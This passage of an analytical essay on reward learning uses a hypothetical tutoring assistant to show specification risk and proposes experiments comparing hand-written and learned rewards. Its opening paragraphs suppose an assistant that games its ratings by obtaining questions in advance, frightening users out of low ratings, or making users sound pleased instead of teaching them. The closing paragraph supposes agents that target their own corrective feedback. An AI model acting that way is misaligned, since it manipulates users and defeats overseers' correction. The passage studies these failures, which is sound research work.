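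Byrnes would consider what a much more capable assistant could do with the same objective. It could obtain the questions in advance or make users afraid to leave a low rating. Raising $c$ wouldn't help, because the assistant could manipulate both terms. Here the error comes from the whole class of rewards, and it stays hidden while the assistant is too weak to exploit it.

With inverse reward design, the assistant would treat first-week ratings as evidence about first-week lessons and remain unsure about the rest. It might then check with the designer before giving up frank correction. But people's weakness for flattery is a systematic error, which the 2017 model of the designer doesn't cover. An assistant that treated ratings as honest apart from random noise would become more and more confident in the wrong answer.

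Finally, even if the designer fixed all of this, the assistant could still learn to make users sound pleased rather than to help them learn. As long as users' learning and sounding pleased go together in training, no training score can distinguish the two behaviors. Testing the assistant with users who enjoy their lessons but learn nothing would distinguish them.

### Evidence that would decide the question

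Researchers could now run an experiment to test whether learning the reward removes specification risk, reduces it or moves it. They would define a true goal, keep its exact scoring formula hidden, and give several teams the same plain-language description of the goal. Half the teams would write a reward by hand, revising it as usual after watching the agent's behavior, while the other half would write an outer objective and let an outer loop find the reward. Both groups would get the same number of working hours, and the researchers would use the hidden formula to score the finished agents on new tasks.

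If learning removes the risk, agents should do well even when a team's outer objective is wrong, which seems unlikely because the outer loop selects rewards using that objective. If learning reduces the risk, the group that learns its rewards should have fewer serious failures, and its advantage should persist in a longer search. If learning only moves the risk, both groups should fail about equally often but for different reasons. To find those reasons, experimenters could replace one part at a time with a better version (the true objective, more varied tasks, longer lifetimes or a wider reward class) and measure how much of the loss disappears. If the true score falls as the search gets longer, learning has made things worse.

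Tests with reversed or random hints can't replace this experiment because their outer objective contains no human error. Studies that measure only the gap between a benchmark's score and human judgement can't replace it either, because they have no group that wrote rewards by hand under the same conditions.

Silver and Sutton's dispute with Byrnes needs a different test, in which agents can influence the feedback that tunes their reward. Experimenters would vary the agents' ability and the delay before feedback arrives, then measure how often correction succeeds. A success rate that held steady or rose with ability would support Silver and Sutton, while a falling rate would support Byrnes, especially if the agents had begun to target the feedback itself. Successful correction of weak agents would do little to settle the dispute, since Byrnes expects correction to look successful until agents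 can plan around it.
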